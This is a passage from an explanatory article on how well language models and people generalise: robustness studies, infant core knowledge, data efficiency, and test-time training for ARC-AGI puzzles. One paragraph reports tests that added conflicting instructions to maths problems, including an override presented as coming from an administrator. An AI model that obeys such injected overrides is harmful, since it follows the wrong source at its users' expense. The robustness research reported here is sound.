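| Reworded | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing errors, numbers intact | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Conflicting instructions added | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

When the numbers were left intact, typing errors made almost no difference to the two stronger models' scores, but they lowered the score of Phi-4-mini, the smallest model, by 25 points. This suggests that damaged numbers explain much of GPT-5.4's fall on the maths problems. They can't explain its losses on tests without arithmetic, such as a drop from 86% to 63% in choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

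Rewording problems exposes a similar divide between weak and strong models. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrote GSM8K problems in emotional language, and 13 of 14 open-weight models became significantly less accurate. The accuracy of GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 fell by 1 to 3%, which was not statistically significant. However, a test with a few hundred problems could easily miss a real fall of that size.

### Looking for the fault inside the network

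In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tried to find out where such errors arise. They tested three older models with seven or eight billion parameters on 677 pairs of problems. The second problem in each pair had different names or wrote a number differently, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". The answer changed from right to wrong in 45.1% of pairs for Mistral-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewriting numbers did more harm than changing names.

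These figures leave out answers that changed from wrong to right, so they don't measure the overall fall in accuracy. If 30% of answers change from right to wrong and 20% change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 10 points.

To locate the fault, Han and colleagues ran a model on both versions of a problem. They then copied the model's internal activity at the altered words from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time, and checked whether the model then answered correctly. This corrected 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3, but only three in Mistral and none in Qwen, so the fault in those two seemed to be spread over many layers.

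The fault was hard to repair even after it had been found. The copying method needs a successful run of the same problem, which nobody has when a model fails in ordinary use. Han and colleagues therefore calculated the average difference in activity between successful and failed runs, and added it to the model's activity as a general correction. This fixed 12.2% of the failures in Llama-3, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. Directly editing Qwen's weights caused slightly more errors than it fixed.

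### Conflicting instructions and impossible questions

The two stronger models in Golsefid's study lost accuracy when she added instructions that contradicted the problem. These ranged from a mild hint at the wrong operation to an override presented as coming from an administrator. A model that obeys such an override has not necessarily reasoned badly, since it may have followed instructions correctly but from the wrong source.

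The clearest weakness was on questions that have no answer. All four models flagged missing essential information in 92 to 95% of cases and fabricated evidence in 78 to 90%. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini flagged it in only 7 to 8% of cases and otherwise calculated an answer as if the premise were valid. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, flagged it in 47%. Golsefid prompted the models for a final number, which may have made them less likely to flag problems, and used another language model to grade the responses. But the three models flagged missing information far more often under the same prompt, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

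### Tests of newer models

Larger models are less affected by some disturbances. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found in *Fragile Thoughts* that small models lost 50 to 60% of their accuracy when a half-finished solution contained a wrong equation, while large models lost much less.

Newer models still lose accuracy when inputs are altered. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (September 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on scientific tasks that take several exchanges to complete. Thirteen kinds of alteration lowered their average accuracy from 88.7% to 83.2%. On the altered tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest at 88.1%, down from 92.7%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored lowest at 75.7%. A long scientific task gives a model more chances to go wrong than a school maths problem, so these falls don't show that newer models are more fragile than GPT-5.4.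 None of these studies includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

### Memorised answers or shallow rules?

The best evidence for memorisation comes from famous puzzles. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that language models scored nearly perfectly on most classic probability paradoxes. When researchers disguised the same paradoxes as new stories, accuracy fell by over 20% on average. In one of these paradoxes, the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. The researchers altered the problem so that switching was wrong, but several models still recommended it.

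*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) applies the same idea to 30 riddles. In one, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so no trick is needed. A model that still mentions the horse is responding to the familiar wording.

Such a mistake involves both memorisation and a shallow rule. The answer comes from the training data, and the rule "if it looks like Monty Hall, switch" works on nearly every version found on the web.

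Memorisation explains the other errors less well. A memorised answer would still be correct once a model has unscrambled a competition problem, so contamination should make that test easier. Memorised answers also can't explain why a model points out missing information but solves a problem with an impossible premise, though a tendency to combine whatever numbers appear in a problem would. Many of the remaining errors in small models come from trouble with unusual tokens and larger numbers.

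Contamination can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) deals with training data that contain reworded test questions. For example, a filter that removes only exact copies would miss a puzzle that says "B is adjacent to A" when the test version says "A is next to B". The templates and variants of *GSM-Symbolic* have been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on them or on similar problems. A model that has seen hundreds of versions of the problem about Natalia's clips could handle new names and numbers well and still generalise only locally.

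## How well do people handle new situations?

Chollet's contrast is a claim about people as well as networks. People do learn new letters and video games very quickly, but they rely on a lot of prior knowledge. When they can't use that knowledge in a task, or the task contradicts it, they slow down or make predictable mistakes.

### One example of a new letter

Someone who has seen an unfamiliar letter once can usually recognise it in another person's handwriting. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum measured this ability in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), using 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. They showed 40 people a single image of a new character and asked them to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

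| Who or what chose | Errors |
|---|---|
| Model that learns drawing programs | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Convolutional network optimised for this task | 8.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |

The most accurate model represents each character as a short program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the small pen movements within each stroke, and where each stroke begins relative to earlier ones. Two versions of a character can differ in most of their pixels and still come from the same strokes. Given one image, the model searches for programs that could have produced it. It then scores how well those programs explain each of the 20 candidates, allowing for some variation in handwriting, and picks the best match.

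The people already knew how to write, and the models had already trained on 30 other alphabets. When Lake and colleagues reduced the models' training to five alphabets, the drawing model's error rate was still only about 4%, while the standard network's rose to between 22 and 24%. The drawing model needed less training because its designers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of strokes. In Chollet's terms, the people's success is closer to broad than to extreme generalisation, because a new letter is still a very familiar kind of thing.

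### Learning a game in minutes

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues asked people to play an unfamiliar Atari game for at least 15 minutes, telling them only which keys to use. They compared the players' scores with those of a Double DQN, a network that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. In all four games tested, people needed only a few minutes to overtake the score the network had reached after 115 hours of play. In two of them, Frostbite and Venture, people also beat the score it had reached after 920 hours. The researchers had chosen those two games because people outperform the network at them, and the other two because people don't.

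Tsividis and colleagues call the comparison with the network's early scores unfair, because people start with a working visual system while the network has to learn to see. Newer networks also learn much faster. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the standard human score in 15 of 26 Atari games. It still scored lower than people at Frostbite and several other games where rewards come only after long exploration.

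One possible reason for people's speed is that they recognise what is on the screen. To test this, the researchers blurred the birds, fish and crabs in Frostbite into generic shapes. This made no significant difference to people's scores in their first game, which averaged 417 points with blurring and 356 without it. Reading the instruction manual beforehand raised the average to 1,848, and watching someone else play for a minute and a half raised it to 1,144. The manual gave players no sequence of moves to copy, which suggests they used it to build a mental model of how the game worked.

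### A player that builds theories

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, turned this idea into a program called EMPA. It assumes that every game consists of several kinds of objects, rules for what happens when two of them touch, and conditions for winning and losing. It then repeats four steps:

1. It scores possible descriptions of the game by how well they predict what has happened so far.
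2. It sets itself the goal of bringing together kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch.
3. It simulates future moves with the best description and searches for a sequence that reaches a goal, such as fetching a key to open a door.
4. It makes its move and observes the result.

The scores come from Bayes' rule:

probability of a description given the play so far ∝ probability of that play under the description × prior probability of the description

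With ten kinds of objects, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA can search them quickly because it assumes that two kinds of objects always affect each other in the same way. One fatal collision with a red block therefore rules out every description in which red blocks are harmless.

The researchers compared EMPA, the Double DQN and 300 people on 90 simple games with four to six levels each. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. They measured

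efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ moves made)

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 moves scores 0.005, about 1,600 times more than one who wins two of the five in 250,000 moves (0.0000032). EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. The Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games, including 22 in which it was more than 10,000 times less efficient. People and EMPA learned to avoid deadly objects after only a handful of collisions, while the Double DQN typically needed hundreds or thousands, much like the network in Chollet's example that learns to avoid traffic only after repeated fatal collisions.

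These results show that EMPA's assumptions are enough for learning at roughly human speed, but not that people learn in the same way. EMPA also had a lot of help, because it received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels and described games in the same language their designers had used to write them. Chollet's stricter standard requires a situation to be new to a system's developers too, and by that standard much of the credit for EMPA's performance belongs to its programmers. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in a world that its language describes less well.

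A player with a model of the game should also be able to change goals, for example by trying to lose as quickly as possible. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a competent Frostbite player could switch goals with little or no further learning. A network that has learned only which action earns the most points would have to learn new values for its actions.

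### Core knowledge

EMPA's assumptions about objects and agents come from research on infants. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that people begin life with a few separate systems of knowledge, which she calls core knowledge. Infants can't say what they expect, but they tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so researchers often measure looking time.

- Infants expect an object to hold together, to move along a continuous path, and to affect other objects only by touching them.
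- They expect agents, such as people, to pursue goals and to take efficient routes to them.
- They have a rough sense of number. At six months they can tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12.
- Young children who have lost their bearings in a room use its shape to find their way again, and often ignore an obvious clue such as a coloured wall.

Researchers disagree about how much of this is innate and how much infants learn in their first months. Either way, these expectations are useful in new situations because they are general. The expectation that things move along continuous paths works for a ball, a cat or a coloured block on a screen, even though screens did not exist when humans evolved.

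### A game without familiar cues

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people depend on prior knowledge by changing a video game so that this knowledge no longer helped. The player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The researchers changed the graphics, and in one version the way to climb ladders, but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. Each version had 120 players, and nobody played more than one.

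| Version | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| The same misleading space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
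| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

People playing the game saved time by knowing what spikes and keys are, but they saved more by making two broader assumptions, that things that stand out are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random. Many gave up, and many of those who finished said they had done so only by memorising the game.

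The result with plain blocks seems to conflict with the blurred version of Frostbite, where hiding what the objects were did not measurably hurt players' performance. A likely explanation is that spikes and keys in this game do what people expect, whereas few people would guess that a bird in Frostbite pushes the player around. Prior knowledge helps to the extent that a game matches it. Designers usually make games that match what people know, because people are their audience, so video games are a favourable test of human learning.

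The same knowledge can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues made another game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. People assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

It is unclear whether prior knowledge accounts for all of people's advantage. In a smaller game that a network could also solve, unfamiliar graphics raised the number of key presses people needed from about 3,000 to about 6,500. The network needed about 4 million with either set of graphics, roughly 600 times as many as people needed with the unfamiliar ones. But people still knew that screens show objects and that arrow keys move characters, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining difference came from this knowledge and how much from a better way of learning.

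### Solutions that people fail to transfer

Extreme generalisation requires people to notice when two different situations share an abstract structure, and they often don't. In 1980 the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads, because a large group would have set off mines. The participants then tried to solve a puzzle about a doctor whose rays can destroy a tumour, but only at a strength that also destroys the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one experiment, about 20% solved the puzzle without a hint and about 90% did so when told that a story they had read might help, so most could apply the general's method but did not realise that it was relevant.

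People also tend to extend unfamiliar curves as straight lines, a mistake typical of ReLU networks. In 1997, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel taught people how one quantity depended on another, using examples from the middle of the range. Outside the range of those examples, people's predictions came close to a straight line even when the true relation was a curve. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) passed such relations along chains of people, each of whom learned from the previous person's answers. Whatever relation a chain started with, it usually ended near a straight line, most often a rising one, because copying gradually replaced the original data with the learners' own prior expectations.

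Someone who recognises a curve as x² can continue it correctly by using knowledge from school. Similarly, a network does better when engineers supply the right coordinates.

Familiar content also affects people's logic. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true, but dogs also need water, so the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. In 1983, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

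Content can also make a problem easier. Suppose four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, one has to turn over the A and the 7. Typically about one person in ten gets this right. In 1982, Griggs and Cox gave students the same kind of problem with the rule that beer drinkers must be over 19. About three quarters correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the person who was too young.

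These failures resemble those of language models that solve a riddle but fail on a disguised version of it. An error after a change of wording therefore isn't enough to show that a model lacks an ability that people have, though the resemblance doesn't show that people and models reason in the same way.

### Evolution and childhood as training

An adult who learns a game in minutes draws on decades of experience and a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Some researchers therefore regard evolution and childhood as pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data. On this view, comparing an adult with an untrained network is unfair. A teenager's 20 hours of driving lessons would correspond to the brief extra training a pretrained model receives for a particular task.

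The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the quantities of data in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, this gives

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words by the age of 18

Patel estimates that the leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If each token counts as a word, 40 trillion tokens is about 190,000 times what the person receives. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* estimates that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years.

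Counting what people see can reverse the comparison. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second to the brain. Over the same waking hours, that makes

10 million bits × 380 million seconds ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 470 terabytes

whereas 40 trillion tokens take up about 80 terabytes at two bytes each. But much of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment before. Patel's estimate of a person's sensory data by adulthood is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, again far less than a model receives. He also points out that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Blind children still learn about objects by touch, but this is good evidence that the sheer volume of sensory data is not what makes people learn so well.

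Evolution can't have supplied anything like a trained network, because the human genome is too small. It has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities, or two bits, so the genome holds at most 0.75 gigabytes, whereas the parameters of the largest models take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the learning process, including what the brain tries to minimise or maximise as it learns.

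A small prior can save a lot of learning. A convolutional network applies the same detectors everywhere in a picture. This rule takes only a few lines of code, and it saves the network from learning to recognise a cat separately in every position. The expectation that objects move along continuous paths might need just as little space in the genome. So although the genome's size limits how much prior knowledge evolution could have stored, that knowledge could still have saved people a great deal of learning.

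### Do models still learn less efficiently than people?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*). He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours.

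Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily. He doubts that it explains their ability in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for people to have evolved specifically to do them. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argues, they may simply have a better learning algorithm. But a recent skill can depend on old abilities, and mathematics may draw on the early sense of number and space. Most people also need years of teaching to learn mathematics.

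Patel argued in June 2026 that it is unclear whether models have become much more efficient learners in recent years, because most of their improvement came from more and better data. His best argument is that even after pretraining, companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of a single skill, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers. Evolution and childhood prepare people to learn, but they don't easily explain this difference, because pretraining has prepared the model too.

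Another explanation is size. Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, while Patel puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. He tests this with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022:

loss = constant + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. When engineers divide their computing power optimally between the two, the size term is 0.28/0.34, or 82%, of the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all. Its data term could therefore be 1.82 times as large for the same loss, which reduces the data needed by a factor of

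1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten, but he thinks people are ahead by a factor of thousands to millions. However, the calculation extends the formula well beyond the models it was fitted to, and a brain may not follow the formula.

People who think the gap is smaller point to what a model can do after training. It can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once, which is about as fast as a person could manage. This kind of learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so it is lost when the text leaves the model's context, unless something keeps a record. Patel's figures measure how much data it takes to build a capable model, and by that measure people need far fewer words. The figures don't measure how much data a trained model needs to learn one new task.

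## How can a model adapt to a new task while solving it?

Test-time adaptation means learning, searching or reasoning about a particular task while solving it. For example, a model can read the documentation for an unfamiliar programming library and then use the library. A system can also update its parameters on the task's own examples, reason about the task at length in text, or search for a program that solves it. These methods spread quickly in 2024. According to ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs the competition on Chollet's first set of ARC-AGI puzzles, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% in that year's contest, and every top entry used test-time adaptation.

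### Retrieving and recombining

In Deep Learning with Python, Chollet compares a trained network to a static database. Training fills it with millions of small functions for processing text, and a prompt works like an address that selects some of them. He argues that the network can't build new functions from the old ones after training. He considers this ability the most important thing missing from ordinary deep learning, because he thinks new situations are mostly new combinations of a fairly small number of familiar elements.

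His own example suggests the claim is too strong. If someone asks a model to explain in the style of a pirate how to sort a list, the model retrieves a fact and a style and applies the style to the fact, which is a simple kind of recombination. The weaker claim that networks recombine what they know unreliably is easier to defend.

Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. The first is based on how similar things are. For example, someone who has seen many beetles forms a rough idea of each type and compares a new beetle with these prototypes. The second is based on finding exactly the same structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code contain the same steps and writes one function to replace both. This can take as few as two examples, whereas abstraction by similarity takes many.

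Each kind does badly at tasks suited to the other. A network needs a huge amount of data to learn to sort five numbers, and even more to sort ten, while a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length. But a programmer might need thousands of lines of explicit rules to recognise handwritten digits with 90% accuracy. Chollet expects extreme generalisation to require both kinds, as when a mathematician senses which approach will work and then proves each step. He accepts that each kind can imitate the other to some extent. The network that learned exact addition modulo 113 using sines and cosines is an example.

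### Learning from examples in the prompt

ARC-AGI puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output. Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same type, with grids of only three cells:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, black, black | black, black, red |
| Example 2 | red, red, green | blue, red, red |
| Example 3 | green, black, red | red, black, blue |
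| Test | black, green, red | ? |

The intended rule is to reverse the row and turn green into blue, so the answer is red, blue, black.

With in-context learning, the prompt contains the three examples and the test input, and the model writes the output to which it assigns the highest probability given that prompt. Its parameters stay fixed, but its calculation depends on the examples through attention. For instance, it could look up what happened to green in example 2 and use that in the answer.

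Chollet thinks the model is only retrieving a function it memorised in training. Even so, the choice of function depends on the examples, which often helps. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% without examples and 50.5% with ten on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult and mostly verbal tasks. Combining skills is harder. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that the model has to recognise that a task is a combination and match each skill to the right step. A model that can reverse a row and can recolour a cell could still fail on a puzzle that needs both.

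### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training changes the parameters too. Akyürek and colleagues first trained language models on artificial puzzles, and then adapted them separately to each test puzzle. On the small puzzle above, their method would work like this:

1. Hide the output of one example and use the other two as the prompt. Doing this for each example gives three practice tasks with known answers, or six if the two remaining examples also swap places.
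2. Make altered copies, applying the same change to every grid in a task. After a quarter turn, each row becomes a column and the rule becomes "flip top to bottom and turn green into blue". Swapping green for yellow changes the rule again. Four rotations and ten colour schemes turn the six tasks into 240, just under the limit of 250 that Akyürek and colleagues set.
3. Train on these tasks for a few steps of gradient descent. The original parameters stay fixed, and training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters.
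4. Solve the test in several rotated and flipped versions and undo the change in each answer. Keep the three most common answers for each kind of change, then submit the two most common overall, since ARC-AGI allows two attempts.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the contribution of each part on 80 puzzles, using a model with one billion parameters:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
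| Full method | 29 |
| Training only on the hidden output, not on those in the prompt | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Training on single input–output pairs, with no other examples in the prompt | 18 |
| No rotated, flipped or recoloured copies | 13 |

Test-time training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on all 400 public puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. The puzzles had been online for years, so the original model may have seen some of them, but that can't explain the increase.

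The altered copies made the largest difference in the table. Engineers use them to give the model prior knowledge that an ARC-AGI puzzle still makes sense after a rotation or a change of colours. BIG-Bench Hard has no such general transformation, and test-time training raised accuracy by less there, from 50.5% to 57.8%. The training helped most with tasks that have a regular structure, such as closing brackets in the right order. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating logical expressions, which takes several steps of calculation.

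### Very small networks

Some systems do nearly all their learning on the puzzles they have to solve. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the company Sapient published in June 2025, has only 27 million parameters and solved 41% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It combines a slow "planning" module with a fast "working" one, an idea its designers took from the brain. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested which parts mattered:

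- An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of the two-module design.
- Feeding the network's answer back into it for improvement had a much larger effect. One such round added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.
- Training on the examples from the 400 test puzzles alone, without 560 other puzzles, still gave 31%.
- Training with 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 cost only about four points.

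When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the test input and a label for the puzzle, not the puzzle's examples. It has to learn during training which rule the label stands for, so its designers include the test puzzles' examples in the training data, but not the answers to the test inputs. ARC Prize regards this as, in effect, test-time training, in which gradient descent stores a program for each puzzle in the network's parameters.

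*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has two layers and about seven million parameters. TRM keeps a current answer and internal notes. In each cycle, it revises the notes six times using the puzzle, the answer and the old notes, and then revises the answer once. It runs for up to 16 rounds of three cycles each. After training on about 1,000 very hard sudokus, it solved 87.4% of new ones, compared with 55.0% for HRM. Doubling the number of layers lowered its score to 79.5%, probably because a larger network overfits so few examples.

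The recursion contributes less on ARC-AGI than the design suggests. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that a trained copy of TRM answered correctly 38.25% of the time after one step and 40.50% after the last. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle raised accuracy more, from 29.25% to 40.00%. With the wrong puzzle label, accuracy fell to zero. This is unsurprising, because the label is the network's only clue to the rule, but it means that this copy can't attempt a new puzzle without more training.

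In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) used a stricter procedure, training the network on one test puzzle at a time and resetting it after each one. TRM's best score was 19.63% starting from random parameters and 37.50% after first training on other puzzles. For VARC, a small network that treats the grids as pictures, the scores were 35.50% and 40.00%. About twenty times as much training on each test puzzle raised the score in every comparison, typically by five or six points, but took more than ten times as much computing. Even these systems benefit from earlier training on other puzzles, and the amount they need depends on their design.

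### Reasoning as search

Reasoning models write a long text before they answer. Each word they write becomes part of the input for the next, so the text serves as working memory. On the small puzzle, a model might test the rule that every cell moves one place to the left, find that example 2 contradicts it, and then try reversing the row. It searches through possible solutions without changing its parameters.

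Companies train models to do this by reinforcement learning. A common version goes through these steps:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times.
2. Software checks the final answers and gives a reward of 1 for a right one and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Each attempt gets a score equal to its reward minus the average reward of the group.
4. Training makes the text of attempts with positive scores more probable and the text of the others less probable.

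If two of eight attempts are right, each correct attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems just beyond a model's ability therefore give it nothing to learn from, and argues for a curriculum that leads up to them.

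Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new. A model that solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning could turn such rare successes into regular ones without adding any ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model failed before this training and solved after it. When the earlier version of the model was given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. Much longer training, however, modestly improved reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that, before reinforcement learning, models can already check their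 work and go back a step, and that they mainly learn when to do so.

Whether this training teaches models to combine skills matters more for adapting to new tasks. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests why. Reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it knew the separate skills. However, the paper notes that another team got models to combine skills without such examples.

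Training a model on some combinations of skills also improves its performance on others. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on two-part problems raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained a model on a game of combining numbers to reach a target, such as making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 7 + 5. The model learned to use more numbers than it had in training and to build expressions with new structures, though some structures remained hard. These results contradict the claim in Chollet's textbook that language models cannot compose functions at all.

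### Writing and testing programs

Program synthesis searches for an explicit program that fits the examples. The difficulty is the number of candidates. With 20 basic operations there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million programs of five steps and about 10 trillion of ten steps. If a network can narrow the choice to three plausible operations at each step, only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ten-step programs remain. Chollet expects this combination to work well because the network supplies intuition about which programs look promising, while running a program shows exactly what it does. On the small puzzle, the search might go as follows:

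1. The network proposes "move every cell one place to the left, and the first cell to the end". This works on example 1. On example 2 it gives red, green, red, so the software rejects it.
2. The network proposes "reverse the row". Example 1 is right, and examples 2 and 3 are each wrong in one cell.
3. The software shows the network these errors. In both cases the program left a cell green that should be blue, so the network adds "then turn green into blue".
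4. The new program gets all three examples right, and the software runs it on the test input to get red, blue, black.

In 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle and revise the most promising ones.

A program can fit every example and still be wrong. "Reverse the row, then turn green into blue at either end" also gets all three examples right, because green never ends up in the middle in any of them. On the test input, however, it gives red, green, black. Most people would prefer the simpler rule, and a search also needs a way to choose among the programs that fit, such as preferring shorter ones or taking their most common output.

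Models that write programs solve different puzzles from models that predict grids directly. Akyürek and colleagues cite a 2024 system whose direct predictor solved 42.2% of the puzzles that its program writer solved. After test-time training, the predictor solved 73.5% of them, so a network that adapts its parameters can learn many of the rules that the program writer expresses as code. Combining program writing with test-time training solved 61.9% of public puzzles, compared with 53.0% for test-time training alone.

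### Is written reasoning a mirage?

One objection to reasoning models is that they only imitate reasoning from their training data, so longer texts widen the training distribution but the model still depends on it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained models from scratch so that they would know exactly what the training data contained. The tasks used two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves every letter one position to the left and the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

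The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write down the intermediate result. They were always right on combinations from the training data. When the training data contained every combination except moving the letters twice, the models got 0.01% of the problems that required moving them twice right. They wrote the correct intermediate result every time but almost always gave the wrong final answer. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters.

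Zhao and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem. With B as the largest possible loss and Δ as the difference between the training and test distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, it gives

loss on test data ≤ loss on training data + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks with more training data

This is an upper limit, so it can't show that a model will fail. Once Δ exceeds 0.5, the limit is higher than B and allows any result. Δ is 1 for a combination that never occurs in training.

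In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke makes three objections to the paper. He argues that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small for us to learn much about large ones from it, that the task is a fixed calculation with no room to try another approach, and that the paper never compares models with people, who also reason badly outside their field. The objection about size is now somewhat weaker, because a later version of the paper reports similar trends in models of up to 14 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on the task. The objection about trying another approach still holds, since the models learned to copy one fixed form of reasoning and got no practice at checking an answer.

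The training data also did little to favour learning a general rule. With two operations there are only four combinations, and memorising three of them works as well in training as learning how to combine operations. The models quickly learned the missing combination once it made up about 0.015% of the data in further training. Reinforcement learning on better data has given different results in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), where a transformer that practised on problems needing at most four steps went on to solve problems needing up to 11. The letter experiments therefore show how narrow training can produce the appearance of reasoning, but they don't establish that all written reasoning is only an appearance.

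### Puzzles of growing size

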